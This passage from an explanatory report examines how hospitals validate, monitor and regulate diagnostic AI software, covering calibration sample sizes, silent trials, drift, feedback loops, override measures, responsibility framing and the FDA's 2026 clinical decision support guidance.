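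She would also save a smaller share of her reading time than the share of examinations cleared. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on an examination tagged as normal and 67 seconds on any other. Those tagged as normal made up 59% of the examinations but only about 46% of the reading time. Her remaining cases would be harder, with few easy ones in between.

### Confident errors

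No deferral rule based on confidence can catch an error that the software makes with high confidence. The version of Ruth's model that left embolism off its list gave pneumonia a probability of 77%. If the hospital had deferred only cases below 70% to a clinician, the software would have made her diagnosis on its own.

If software wrongly reports cancer, a radiologist looks again or the woman has more tests, which usually reveals the mistake. If it wrongly clears her and nobody reads the images, the mistake stays hidden until she has symptoms or comes back for her next screening. In the example with 1,000 X-rays, the system cleared three ill patients with scores below 20. A clinician reviewing the X-rays in that range would have caught two of them but raised 30 false alarms, so the rule did not send those X-rays to a clinician. That may be reasonable, but the hospital should know that it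 is missing some ill patients in order to avoid false alarms.

Eisemann and colleagues simulated treating every normal-tagged examination as final, with no human reading. Cancer detection was still 16.7% higher than without AI, and 15.0% fewer women were recalled for tests. This approach would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists in the AI group had found among 154,891 examinations tagged as normal, or about one in 7,700.

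The true number is probably higher, because the 20 include only cancers that a radiologist noticed. In the control group, where neither radiologist used the AI software when reporting, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software had tagged as normal. That is 23 per 100,000, compared with 13 in the AI group. The tag may have made radiologists less careful. However, they sent about 5% of these examinations for discussion in both groups, which suggests that they were still looking. The difference also just misses statistical significance on a simple test.

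It is hard to tell whether a second human reader would have caught more interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* reports that the version of the AI used in MASAI gave its top score of 10 to only 45% of interval cancers in a Norwegian study. Under MASAI's rule, the other 55% would have had one reader instead of two. But a second reader might not have found many of them. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked for visible signs of cancer in the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers and found them in only 37.

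A hospital that stops reading the confident cases could check a random sample for errors, but the errors are so rare that it would have to read many cases to find one. Checking 5% of the normal-tagged examinations in PRAIM's AI group would have required reading about 7,700 of them and, on average, would have found one of the 20 known cancers. The other source of evidence is interval cancers, which in PRAIM take two to three years of follow-up to count.

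## Local testing, monitoring and responsibility

A developer's test results come from other hospitals' patients. *From Algorithm to Bedside* warns that good results at one outside hospital don't guarantee the same performance at the next, so a hospital that buys diagnostic software has to test it locally. Before clinicians see any scores, the hospital should run the software silently, check calibration overall and for each patient group, choose a threshold and train its staff. Once clinicians can see the scores, the hospital has to monitor them and already know what would make it switch the software off.

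### Testing silently

In a silent trial, the software scores real patients as they arrive, but the clinicians treating them can't see the scores. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a children's hospital in Toronto. The program tested there reads ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, kidney swelling caused by poor urine drainage, and predicts which kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on images held back from the development data. In the silent trial it was 0.50, and the program classified every kidney as obstructed.

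The researchers first suspected that the poor result came from differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and had a different mix of left and right kidneys. Giving the program each infant's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the researchers converted the new images to JPEGs before running the program, the AUROC rose to 0.85.

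The threshold still needed adjusting. The researchers had chosen it to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys. With the format corrected, it caught 98% but correctly cleared only 32% of the unobstructed ones, compared with 69% in the development test. The program was ranking kidneys fairly well by then, so a higher threshold might have spared many infants a false alarm. A hospital can make that adjustment during a silent trial without affecting anyone's care.

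The hospital can also use the results as evidence in its own safety review. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, an NHS team used a silent run to choose the software's settings and prepare a safety case, a written argument that the system is safe enough to use.

A silent trial gives the hospital its cleanest measurement of accuracy, because nobody's treatment depends on the score yet. It can't show how clinicians will react to the scores or whether patients will do better.

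### How many cases a test needs

If a well-calibrated system gives n cases a score of 90%, the share it gets right will vary by chance around 90%, with a standard error of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / n)

| Cases scored 90% | Standard error | Range that would contain about 95% of results |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.7 points | 77–100% |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 84–96% |
| 400 | 1.5 points | 87–93% |
| 900 | 1.0 point | 88–92% |

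Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. Twenty cases are far too few to be reassuring, because a system that was right only 80% of the time would get at least 18 of 20 right about one time in five. With 100 cases, the same system would get at least 90 right less than one time in 100.

A hospital that sees 50 cases a month with a score near 90% will have 100 of them in two months. Collecting 100 such cases from a group that makes up 5% of its patients would take more than three years, and the developer may well have replaced the software by then.

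Kwong and colleagues ran into this problem when they checked their retrained program in a second silent trial. It caught over 90% of the obstructed kidneys in every group where they could calculate a figure, and they took this as support for its safety. But the data contained only six observations of obstructed kidneys in girls, and only one obstructed kidney among infants with swelling on both sides. A program that caught just 60% of obstructed kidneys in girls would still catch all six about one time in 20.

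Checking calibration across the whole range of scores takes even more patients. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (2024), Riley, Snell and colleagues simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated covid-19 model, each with 100 patients. At a predicted risk of 90%, the calibration curves' estimates of the actual rate ranged from about 60% to 100%. Common rules of thumb are at least 100 patients with the condition and 100 without it to estimate the AUROC and calibration slope, and 200 of each for a reliability diagram. Riley and colleagues consider these only a starting point, because the right number also depends on how the scores are spread. They provide software that calculates the number needed for a particular model.

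At Michigan's sepsis rate of 4.1%, a hospital would need about 4,900 patients to find 200 with sepsis. With 4,000 admissions a year, that would take 15 months. Finding 200 cases in a group that made up a tenth of its patients would take 12 years. Small hospitals could pool their results, but pooling can hide local differences like those in the Epic score. For the smallest groups, the results will often be inconclusive, and an interval can show how uncertain they are.

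### Training staff and planning the shutdown

Before clinicians start using the scores, staff need to know which conditions the software doesn't cover, how it handles missing inputs and whether its confidence score is a probability. The mistakes it made during the silent trial would make good teaching cases. But training alone isn't enough, because some pathologists in the larynx experiment accepted wrong answers that had low confidence scores, despite having a tutorial.

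The hospital should write its shutdown rule before launch, while nobody depends on the software. For example, it could review each batch of 100 cases in which the software reported around 90% confidence, investigate if 17 or more are wrong, and switch the software off if 20 or more are wrong.

| Errors in a batch of 100 | Chance if the system is right 90% of the time | Chance if it is right 80% of the time |
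|---|---|---|
| 17 or more | 2% | 81% |
| 20 or more | 0.2% | 54% |

With monthly batches, a system that still worked properly would trigger at least one needless investigation in about 22% of years and a needless shutdown in about 2%. A hospital that used the common p < .05 standard every month would get a false alarm in nearly half of all years.

Staff can detect some faults without first collecting patient outcomes. If the share of patients flagged doubles overnight, or blood results stop reaching the model, someone should be able to turn the software off immediately, at any hour. The hospital also has to decide what staff will do while it is off.

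There is little evidence on how well such arrangements work. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched for peer-reviewed studies up to February 2026 and found only 18 on what happens to clinical AI after development. Only some of those monitored a system in live use. Monitoring seemed more useful when it was tied to a planned response, but they don't regard this as a validated standard.

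### When patients, tests or coding change

Drift is a change in the data, or in how the data relate to the condition, that makes a model less reliable over time. For example, a hospital might open a cancer unit and start admitting patients whose blood counts are unlike any in the training data.

A change in a test can have the same effect. Suppose the invented sepsis model counts any lactate above 2 as high, and the laboratory buys a new analyser that reads slightly higher than the old one. For a patient with Ruth's signs, a lactate result that would have been 1.9 is now 2.1, which raises her risk score from 11% to 49%.

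Changes in how staff code diagnoses can distort the records used to check the model. If staff begin recording sepsis in milder cases, more flagged patients will count as having it, and the positive predictive value will rise even though neither the patients nor the software has changed.

Drift harms some models much more than others. *Identifying and evaluating barriers for the implementation of machine learning* reports a 2022 experiment in which drift cut the AUROC of a kidney injury model from 0.86 to 0.70, while models predicting readmission to intensive care lost only 0.01 to 0.03.

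A hospital can monitor the inputs, the scores or the outcomes. Inputs and scores are quick to check. In Toronto, counting positive results would have exposed the file-format problem within days, because every kidney came back positive. But a shift in the inputs may be harmless, and a harmful change may leave the average score unchanged. Outcomes are the best evidence of whether the software still works, but they arrive late or not at all. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that US and European regulators urge hospitals and developers to monitor for drift but don't specify how, and that many health systems lack the staff and equipment to do it routinely.

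### When the software prevents what it predicts

Outcomes become harder to interpret once clinicians act on the scores. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours. If a doctor sees a high score and gives fluids and a steroid, and the patient's blood pressure holds, the score looks like a false alarm in the records.

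The last section's example of an alert for 1,000 patients shows how much this can matter. Suppose the alert prompts treatment that prevents the condition in 20 of the 40 correctly flagged patients.

| | Without treatment | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Alert, then the condition | 40 | 20 |
| Alert, no condition | 95 | 115 |
| No alert, then the condition | 10 | 10 |
| No alert, no condition | 855 | 855 |
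| Positive predictive value | 30% | 15% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |

The model is as good as before, and 20 people are better off. But a hospital that trusted the right-hand column might recalibrate the scores downwards. Fewer patients would then reach the threshold, and some of those 20 would lose the treatment that protected them.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated the problem in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When the model raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, the apparent sensitivity differed from its true value by about 40%, and the positive predictive value by about 65%. They correct for this by estimating how many cases the extra treatment prevented and adding them back. In the example, the corrected positive predictive value would be (20 + 20) / 135, or about 30%.

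In the simulations, this correction came close to the true figures. In a real hospital, staff wouldn't know that the number to add back is 20. They would have to estimate it from how much more often patients receive the treatment and how well the treatment works, and an error in either would carry through to the result. The method also handles only one prediction per patient, so it can't yet correct a sepsis score that updates every 15 minutes.

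Among patients who never set off an alert, 10 in 865 develop the condition, and this is the one figure in the table that needs no correction. These patients get the same care as before, as long as clinicians respond only to alerts, so the share stays the same. If it rises, the hospital has reason to worry, because better treatment of flagged patients can't explain the increase.

A hospital could also hide the scores for a random group of patients and measure accuracy in that group. Ansari and colleagues point out that this becomes ethically difficult once the software is part of normal care. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomising whole wards or hospitals instead, though such trials are expensive and can take years. They also recommend recording how often clinicians follow the software's advice. If clinicians nearly always follow it and the predicted event becomes rarer, a falling positive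 predictive value may mean that their actions are preventing the event.

The bias can also run in the opposite direction, making alerts look more accurate than they are. When an alert prompts a blood culture and antibiotics, those orders can count towards Wong and colleagues' definition of sepsis. Treatment is less of a problem for software that identifies something already present, such as the consolidation in Ruth's lungs at nine in the evening, because nothing her doctor did next could change whether it was there at that time.

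Self-fulfilling predictions are more dangerous. In another example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance, so she doesn't get it and dies. After enough such deaths, the developer retrains the model on the new records, and it predicts a 0% chance for the next patient like her. A steady AUROC, which measures discrimination, therefore doesn't prove that a model is safe. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can go on discriminating well after launch while its use harms patients, and that worse discrimination can be a sign of benefit.

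### What override rates leave out

A doctor may dismiss a sepsis alert because she has already started antibiotics, not because she disagrees with it. Override rates are therefore an imperfect measure of disagreement, though they are tempting to monitor because a hospital can count them the same day.

*Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, the study behind the 1.7% override rate quoted earlier, reports that its method cut overrides from 87.64% to 33.29%. No clinician made any of these overrides, although the paper describes them as clinicians' decisions. A language model, Qwen 2.5, diagnosed 6,689 past hospital cases of cardiovascular disease and rated its own confidence in each diagnosis. A formula combined that confidence with the length of the diagnosis and its similarity to the one in the patient's record. If the total fell below a threshold, the researchers counted an override.

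Adjusting the confidence thresholds, similarity scoring and other settings lowered the override rate from 87.64%. A threshold of zero would have eliminated overrides.

Nor did the study measure correctness independently. The recorded diagnosis is one of the ingredients of the formula, and a doctor with a new patient wouldn't have it yet. Confidence counts for so much that agreement with the record can hardly matter. When the model rated its explanation as highly transparent, the total was

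0.5 × confidence + 0.3 × similarity + 0.2 × length score

and the threshold was 0.55. With a confidence of 0.95 (after the researchers' rescaling) and a diagnosis of the preferred length, the first and last terms alone come to 0.675. The formula would accept that diagnosis even at the lowest similarity the researchers allowed, 0.1. So a low override rate for confident answers is largely built in. The researchers plan to compare their method with real physicians' overrides in future work.

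(The paper gives the 1.7% as 390 of 2,298 cases, which would be 17%. The other totals imply that the count should be 40, so the percentage is probably right and the count a misprint.)

Two hypothetical hospitals illustrate what a better measure would detect. Each has 1,000 predictions, 100 of them wrong, and clinicians at each hospital override 100 predictions.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
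| Software wrong, clinician overrides | 60 | 10 |
| Software wrong, clinician accepts | 40 | 90 |
| Software right, clinician overrides | 40 | 90 |
| Software right, clinician accepts | 860 | 810 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong answers overridden | 60% | 10% |
| Right answers overridden | 4% | 10% |

At Hospital B, clinicians' overrides are no better than random ones. The hospital should monitor the last two rows, ideally with separate figures for high and low confidence scores. It should also look separately at errors that could cause serious harm, since a missed clot matters more than a wrongly named rash.

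To get these figures, a hospital needs reviewers to judge each diagnosis from later evidence, such as a scan or a biopsy, without knowing the score or the clinician's decision. They could review every override and a random sample of the accepted answers. If Hospital A reviewed 90 of its 900 accepted answers, it would expect to find about four errors, which would suggest about 40 among all 900. With so few errors in the sample, the true total could be anywhere from about 16 to 98, and clinicians could have caught anywhere from 38% to 79% of the software's errors, so a larger sample would be worth the work.

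### Telling doctors who is responsible

A hospital also has to tell its staff who is responsible when they use the software, and the wording might affect their diagnoses. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) randomly assigned 105 licensed physicians to four groups and analysed results from the 96 who passed attention checks. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from the Chinese medical licensing exam, saw a diagnosis from GPT-5.2, and could revise their own if the two differed.

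One group read that the physician alone was responsible for the final diagnosis. Another read that the physician and the AI shared responsibility equally. Whenever members of a "dynamic" group disagreed with the AI, they got a prompt to check the facts and take responsibility for the decision. The control group read nothing about responsibility.

| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
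|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 15.0 points |
| Physician responsible | 59.6% (p = .93) | 19.3 points (p = .29) |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% (p = .07) | 38.3 points (p < .001) |
| Dynamic | 71.7% (p = .004) | 4.0 points (p = .003) |

(The p-values compare each group with the control group.)

Telling physicians that they alone were responsible made no clear difference, but telling them that they shared responsibility with the AI made their confidence a much worse guide to their accuracy and may have lowered their accuracy too. Liu and Wu suggest that physicians who were told this became less vigilant, but they didn't measure vigilance.

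The dynamic group's large gain of 12.5 points may not be due to responsibility. The article says that the groups differed only in how they were told about responsibility, but according to the trial's registered protocol, also titled *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, the dynamic group also saw the AI's confidence level. If so, the confidence level could explain some or all of the gain. A prompt to think again might also work just as well without mentioning responsibility.

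The confidence figures are also puzzling. Liu and Wu define the gap as the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy. But if a perfectly calibrated physician had a 70% chance of being right on each of ten cases, her accuracy would differ from her stated confidence by about 11 points on average, through luck alone. An average gap of 4 points across the group is hard to reach unless the researchers let overconfident and underconfident physicians cancel out, which could make the group look well calibrated even if many of its members were not.

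The trial's conduct also raises questions. The article says that the researchers preregistered their plan before collecting data and that the experiment began in December 2025. The protocol gives a November start and says only that preregistration came before the formal analysis. The researchers entered the trial in a clinical trial registry afterwards, so the journal's editor advises readers to assess its claims carefully. The four groups also ended up with exactly 24 physicians each, which simple randomisation would produce about once in 900 attempts. The platform may have kept recruiting until every group was full, which would be harmless, but the article doesn't describe this.

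A hospital could reasonably test a prompt that appears only when the doctor and the software disagree. Liu and Wu warn that alert fatigue might weaken the prompt's effect over time, and ten cases in one sitting can't show whether it would.

### Who answers for the decision

In a US malpractice case, the court generally asks whether the doctor gave the care that a reasonably competent colleague would have given in the same situation. Neither what the software displays nor whether the doctor follows it settles legal responsibility on its own.

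If Ruth's doctor relied on "pneumonia 77%" and never examined Ruth's legs, the doctor would have trouble blaming the software, because a competent doctor looks for a clot when a patient is struggling to breathe. If the screen had shown "embolism 32%" and the doctor had decided against a scan, Ruth's lawyer would certainly bring up the 32%. The doctor's best answer would be a note, written at the time, that gave a good clinical reason for not scanning.

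Doctors who follow a calibrated score can still be blamed in hindsight. Suppose a hospital scans for a clot only when the probability is above 10%. Among patients who score 5%, one in 20 has a clot, and that patient might sue. A written threshold, with the reasons for it, would help show that the decision not to scan was sensible at the time. It would also document the hospital's choices, including any threshold it could not justify.

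Hospitals and manufacturers can also face claims, for example if a hospital ignored a known fault in its data feed or a manufacturer sold a defective product. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* calls the physician a "learned intermediary". Under this doctrine, a manufacturer can meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor, who then decides what is right for the patient. Liu and Wu say that current arrangements often place most of the liability on the individual clinician, even when several technical and organisational failures caused the harm. That seems unfair to a doctor who can't see which inputs were missing or who set the threshold.

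Anyone reviewing such a case would need to know what was on the screen. A useful log would record the software version, the inputs and how old they were, the score, the threshold, and what the clinician decided and why. It would also supply the data for the override measures above.

### Losing the skill to disagree

Doctors who get used to diagnostic software may become worse at working without it. That would hurt patients whenever the software was off, and it would also make doctors less able to catch the software's mistakes.

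The best-known evidence on whether diagnostic software erodes doctors' skills is a 2025 study of colonoscopy. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a more recent paper from Norway, describes the study as showing a deskilling effect after doctors began using software that points out polyps. A loss of skill would matter to patients because doctors who find more adenomas prevent more bowel cancers and deaths. But comparing doctors before and after the software arrived can't prove that it made them worse, since their patients or workload may have changed in the meantime. The Norwegian paper says there is still little evidence on whether such software improves or erodes skill over time.

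Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found the opposite for beginners. When they later worked independently, doctors who had trained with the software did better on quality measures than doctors who had trained conventionally. But the study had only six endoscopists, so a small difference in talent between the groups could explain the result. Both findings could also be true, because beginners have to learn what a polyp looks like, while experienced doctors have to keep up the habit of searching.

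Roser and colleagues found that endoscopists were no less accurate when they lost the software's help, but this was a single experiment and doesn't show what happens after months of routine use. A hospital could schedule some sessions without the software and track the results, but detecting a decline could take a long time. If the detection rate fell from 25% to 20%, comparing 400 examinations from before the drop with 400 from after would miss it more often than not.

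### What hospitals do now

*New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) cites research showing that 61% of US hospitals using AI had tested its accuracy on their own data, and only 44% had tested it for bias. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. Small hospitals are more likely to buy a finished product and trust the vendor's assurances, and they may have no one who could run an audit.

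The main guidance comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry body. On 17 September 2025, they published a framework for deploying, governing and monitoring AI tools, according to Katten's *New Joint Commission Guidance On The Use Of Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare*. As of April 2026, the Joint Commission had not made the framework a condition of accreditation.

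Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that in 2026 CHAI followed up with governance playbooks and the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification. The playbooks cover topics such as risk assessment, staff training and the management of outside suppliers. To be certified, a hospital must show that it has the governance, safeguards, monitoring and education to use AI responsibly. The Joint Commission does not validate or certify individual products, so a certified hospital could still be using a badly calibrated confidence score.

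## Device regulation in the United States

The FDA reviews individual products, but only those that count as medical devices. Software that helps to diagnose disease has long counted as a device, and a developer may need the FDA's authorisation before selling it. In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition. Software is excluded only if it meets all four criteria in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

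### The four criteria

The agency explains how it applies the criteria in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). In plain terms, they are:

1. The software doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns or signals from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
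3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that the developer doesn't intend her to rely mainly on the software.

None of the four criteria refers to a percentage, so a confidence score alone doesn't determine whether software is a device. That depends on how the software arrives at the score and what the clinician is supposed to do with it.

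Under Criterion 1, any program that analyses the image itself is a device, so Ruth's X-ray classifier is one. The FDA applies this rule even to software that only offers a ranked list of possible diagnoses. A program that reads the radiologist's written report can pass the criterion, because a report is medical information. A summary of what an authorised image program found is also medical information, so a second program that took the classifier's score of 82 for consolidation as text might not be a device.

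Repeated measurements are harder to classify. The FDA treats a single blood pressure reading as medical information and the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, but accepts that there is a continuum between them. In its examples, daily blood chemistry results are medical information, while hourly pulse and oxygen readings are a pattern, as are repeated troponin tests (which detect heart damage) over 24 hours. A sepsis model that used the trend in Ruth's pulse over the evening would probably fail Criterion 1, but one that used only her latest reading might pass, even if it recalculated the score every 15 minutes.

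Criterion 2 mostly complements Criterion 1, but it also requires that well-understood and accepted sources, such as guidelines or peer-reviewed studies, support the information's relevance to patient care. A machine learning model that found a useful predictor in an obscure field of the record might not meet this requirement, however accurate it was.

Under Criterion 3, the exclusion covers only software for professionals, so the language-model tool would be a device if Ruth typed in her own symptoms. The form of the answer matters too. A list of options meets the criterion, ranked or not, but a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive" does not. "Pneumonia 52%, embolism 32%, heart failure 12%, lung disease flare 4%" looks like a ranked list of diagnostic options, while "Pneumonia 52%" on its own is a specific diagnostic output. The law therefore favours the list,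 which would have shown Ruth's doctor the clot. But lists are not safer in general, since the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment followed GPT-4's wrong answers far more often when they saw a list.

To meet Criterion 4, software must give clinicians the information to review the basis for its recommendations, and they must have time to do so. The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet it, because clinicians are unlikely to have that time. The FDA judges software by the use its developer intends, so a language-model tool sold for routine clinic appointments might pass while a version sold for emergencies would probably fail, even if both gave Ruth's doctor the same 0.85.

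### Risk scores since 2022

The FDA's previous guidance, which Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* dates to 28 September 2022, was stricter about scores. In it, the agency said that it should regulate software that gives a risk score or the probability of a condition, MedTech Dive reported. It treated the probability of a specific disease as a specific diagnostic output, which fails Criterion 3. A developer could not meet Criterion 3 by explaining the score better, because explanations only help with Criterion 4.

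The FDA replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026, and the new version drops the statement about risk scores. The FDA does not say that risk scores meet Criterion 3, and a specific output still fails it. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA now offers enforcement discretion, meaning it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements. The first example is software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test.

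The example doesn't fit the rule very well. A 12% risk of a heart attack is not a recommendation, so it can't be the only appropriate one. The FDA evidently means to cover some risk scores, but a developer whose score differs from the examples has little guidance on whether it is covered.

The rule is easier to apply to a diagnosis. In another FDA example, software that works from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values may show a single diagnosis "when alternative diagnoses are highly improbable". The FDA doesn't put a number on "highly improbable", and in practice the software would often have to use its own probabilities to determine whether the alternatives qualify.

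Suppose a developer shows a single diagnosis whenever the model gives it a probability of at least 95%, but the model is right in only 80% of those cases. In the other 20%, the doctor would not see the correct diagnosis on the screen. Whether the software stays within the FDA's terms therefore depends on its calibration, which the guidance never mentions. An output of "Pneumonia 52%" would not qualify in any case, because a 32% chance of a clot is not highly improbable.

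### Discretion and exclusion

A developer can sell excluded software and software under enforcement discretion without the FDA's authorisation, but the two have different legal footings. Congress created the exclusion. If software meets all four criteria, it isn't a device, and the FDA can't change that by rewriting its guidance. (The health secretary can bring a type of software back under device law, but only through a formal order, after public comment, which finds that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.)

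Software under enforcement discretion is still a device. The guidance describes what the FDA currently intends to do, but it creates no legal rights and does not bind the agency. The FDA could withdraw the discretion and require authorisation, and the developer might then need clinical studies it had never run. This could happen quickly. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA issued the January guidance without asking for public comment, which they consider unusual for changes that were more than minor.

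Enforcement discretion also applies only to programs that fail Criterion 3 alone. It does not cover programs that read images, which fail Criterion 1, or programs for urgent decisions, which fail Criterion 4.

This helps to explain a correction the FDA made on 29 January 2026, when it reissued the guidance after deleting a leftover reference to time-critical decisions from two pages to match the 6 January update. Both passages describe what fails Criterion 3. If they had still listed urgency as a reason for failing, a developer might have argued that the new discretion excused it. In the corrected text, urgency counts against software under Criterion 4, which the discretion doesn't cover.

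### Pairs of examples

The guidance has dozens of examples, and many differ in only one or two features. The FDA pairs the software in the first three rows of this table. The last row combines two examples that the FDA gives separately.

| Software | Status | Similar software | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events | Enforcement discretion | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours | Regulated device |
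| Suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values | Enforcement discretion | Makes a definitive diagnosis from images or waveforms | Regulated device |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Enforcement discretion | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care | Regulated device |
| Suggests extra breast screening from family history, past mammogram results and a genetic test | Not a device, if it meets Criterion 4 | Lists follow-up options after a mammogram without explaining them adequately | Regulated device |

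The cardiovascular pair shows that regulation can depend on the time horizon. Two programs could use the same inputs and the same kind of model, and the FDA would regulate only the one that predicted events in the next 24 hours, presumably because a doctor would have to act on it at once. The guidance doesn't set a cutoff between 24 hours and the indefinite future. Ninety days is long enough to avoid regulation in the transplant example, but a developer with a seven-day risk score would have to guess whether the FDA would regulate it. The FDA also regulates software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings, and classes that prediction as time-critical without mentioning a horizon.

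In the diagnosis pair, the regulated version differs from the permitted one in that it uses images and is definitive. The images alone would be enough to make it regulated. The permitted version resembles Ruth's language-model tool, provided that the tool works from text and its developer doesn't intend it for emergencies. Since the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device by June 2026, companies that sell such tools for diagnosis in the United States presumably rely on the exclusion or the discretion.

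Sepsis alerts are subject to device regulation. The FDA gives the example of software that analyses a patient's medical information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and sets off an alarm. This software fails Criterion 3 because its output is specific and Criterion 4 because the decision is urgent. An alert like the one from Ruth's sepsis model fits that description. Removing the alarm and leaving only the score might not avoid regulation, because a short-term sepsis score would still closely resemble the 24-hour cardiovascular score.

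The mammogram follow-up tool counts as a device only because of inadequate disclosure. It uses the patient's record and the radiologist's report to give the clinician a list of options, and it leaves her plenty of time to consider them. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and provides a summary of its performance. But the clinician can't tell which information the tool took from the record or which factors most influenced the result. She also lacks details about the data, such as how the cases varied by site, breast density and ethnicity, and whether the developer tested the software on separate cases.

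The developer could take this tool out of FDA regulation by publishing those details, without making it more accurate. A less accurate tool with better documentation would not count as a device.

### What a developer should disclose

For software to meet Criterion 4, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended users and patients, the required inputs and the quality those inputs should have. It also recommends a plain-language description of the algorithm, covering its general method, the data the algorithm is based on and the results of the studies that tested it. The output should show which inputs for the particular patient are missing, corrupted or unexpected.

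The advice on missing inputs would have helped Ruth's doctor, because a line reading "lactate not measured" would have shown that Ruth's 11% risk of sepsis rested on an assumption.

But the FDA doesn't ask in the guidance for displayed probabilities to be calibrated, and the word "calibration" doesn't appear in it. The FDA also doesn't specify which results developers should report from their validation studies, so a developer could report only the AUROC, which doesn't measure calibration.

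The guidance doesn't call for developers to test how a percentage affects clinicians' decisions either. It comes closest when it notes that, in some cases, developers may need usability testing to find out whether their software meets Criterion 4. Such a test could show that clinicians can find and understand the basis for a recommendation without showing that they diagnose more patients correctly or can tell the software's right answers from its wrong ones.

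The FDA gives three examples of software that meets Criterion 4. None of them displays a probability, so a developer can't use them as a guide to presenting a result such as "pneumonia 85%". One matches patients with kidney failure to treatment guidelines. Another ranks cancer drugs by searching a database of clinical studies, and the third suggests follow-up for patients with chronic lung disease based on their age and how far they walk.

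This is also only advice, and developers may use another approach as long as clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. A developer that concludes its software isn't a device has no reason to submit it to the FDA, so the agency would not normally check whether the disclosures are adequate.

### Whether a doctor can review a percentage

The FDA's interpretation of Criterion 4 centers on automation bias, which the agency believes gets worse when clinicians are in a hurry. It therefore regulates software for urgent decisions and asks for more information from other software.

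The experiments described earlier suggest that time and information may not be enough. Some pathologists missed cancers on the larynx slides despite a correct low-confidence label.

Independent review is most realistic when the clinician can repeat the software's reasoning. A kidney specialist can open the treatment guideline and check whether the patient meets its conditions. Ruth's doctor can check the facts that the language model used, but she can't work out whether 0.85 should have been 0.60. The best she can do is reach her own diagnosis and compare it with the software's. Software could encourage this by withholding its answer until she has recorded hers, but the FDA doesn't recommend that design.

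Under the statute, Criterion 4 depends on what the developer intends and doesn't strictly require clinicians to carry out a review. Software could therefore meet it even if most users accepted every answer without a review.

Supporters of lighter rules can argue that the FDA's 2022 guidance went beyond what Congress wanted. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* reports that Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana objected in April 2024 that the guidance departed from the Cures Act. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that FDA commissioner Marty Makary presented the new version as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

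A doctor can calculate a patient's long-term cardiovascular risk from a published formula, and it is hard to see why software should need the FDA's permission to do the same calculation. A rule that permits lists but not single answers also gives developers a reason to add implausible diagnoses.

The argument is weaker for scores that nobody outside the company has tested, which may include those from a new machine-learning model or a percentage that a language model generates as text. The FDA's guidance does not distinguish these from published formulas. It mentions AI only as one example of a method that a developer might describe.

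Commentators disagree about how much has changed. Medmarc describes the rewrite as a significant relaxation, while Covington doesn't see a fundamental deregulatory shift, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. Each description fits some software, because little has changed for image classifiers or sepsis alarms, but a developer of a long-term risk score can now skip a review that the FDA would have expected in 2025.

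### What the FDA asked of a sepsis score

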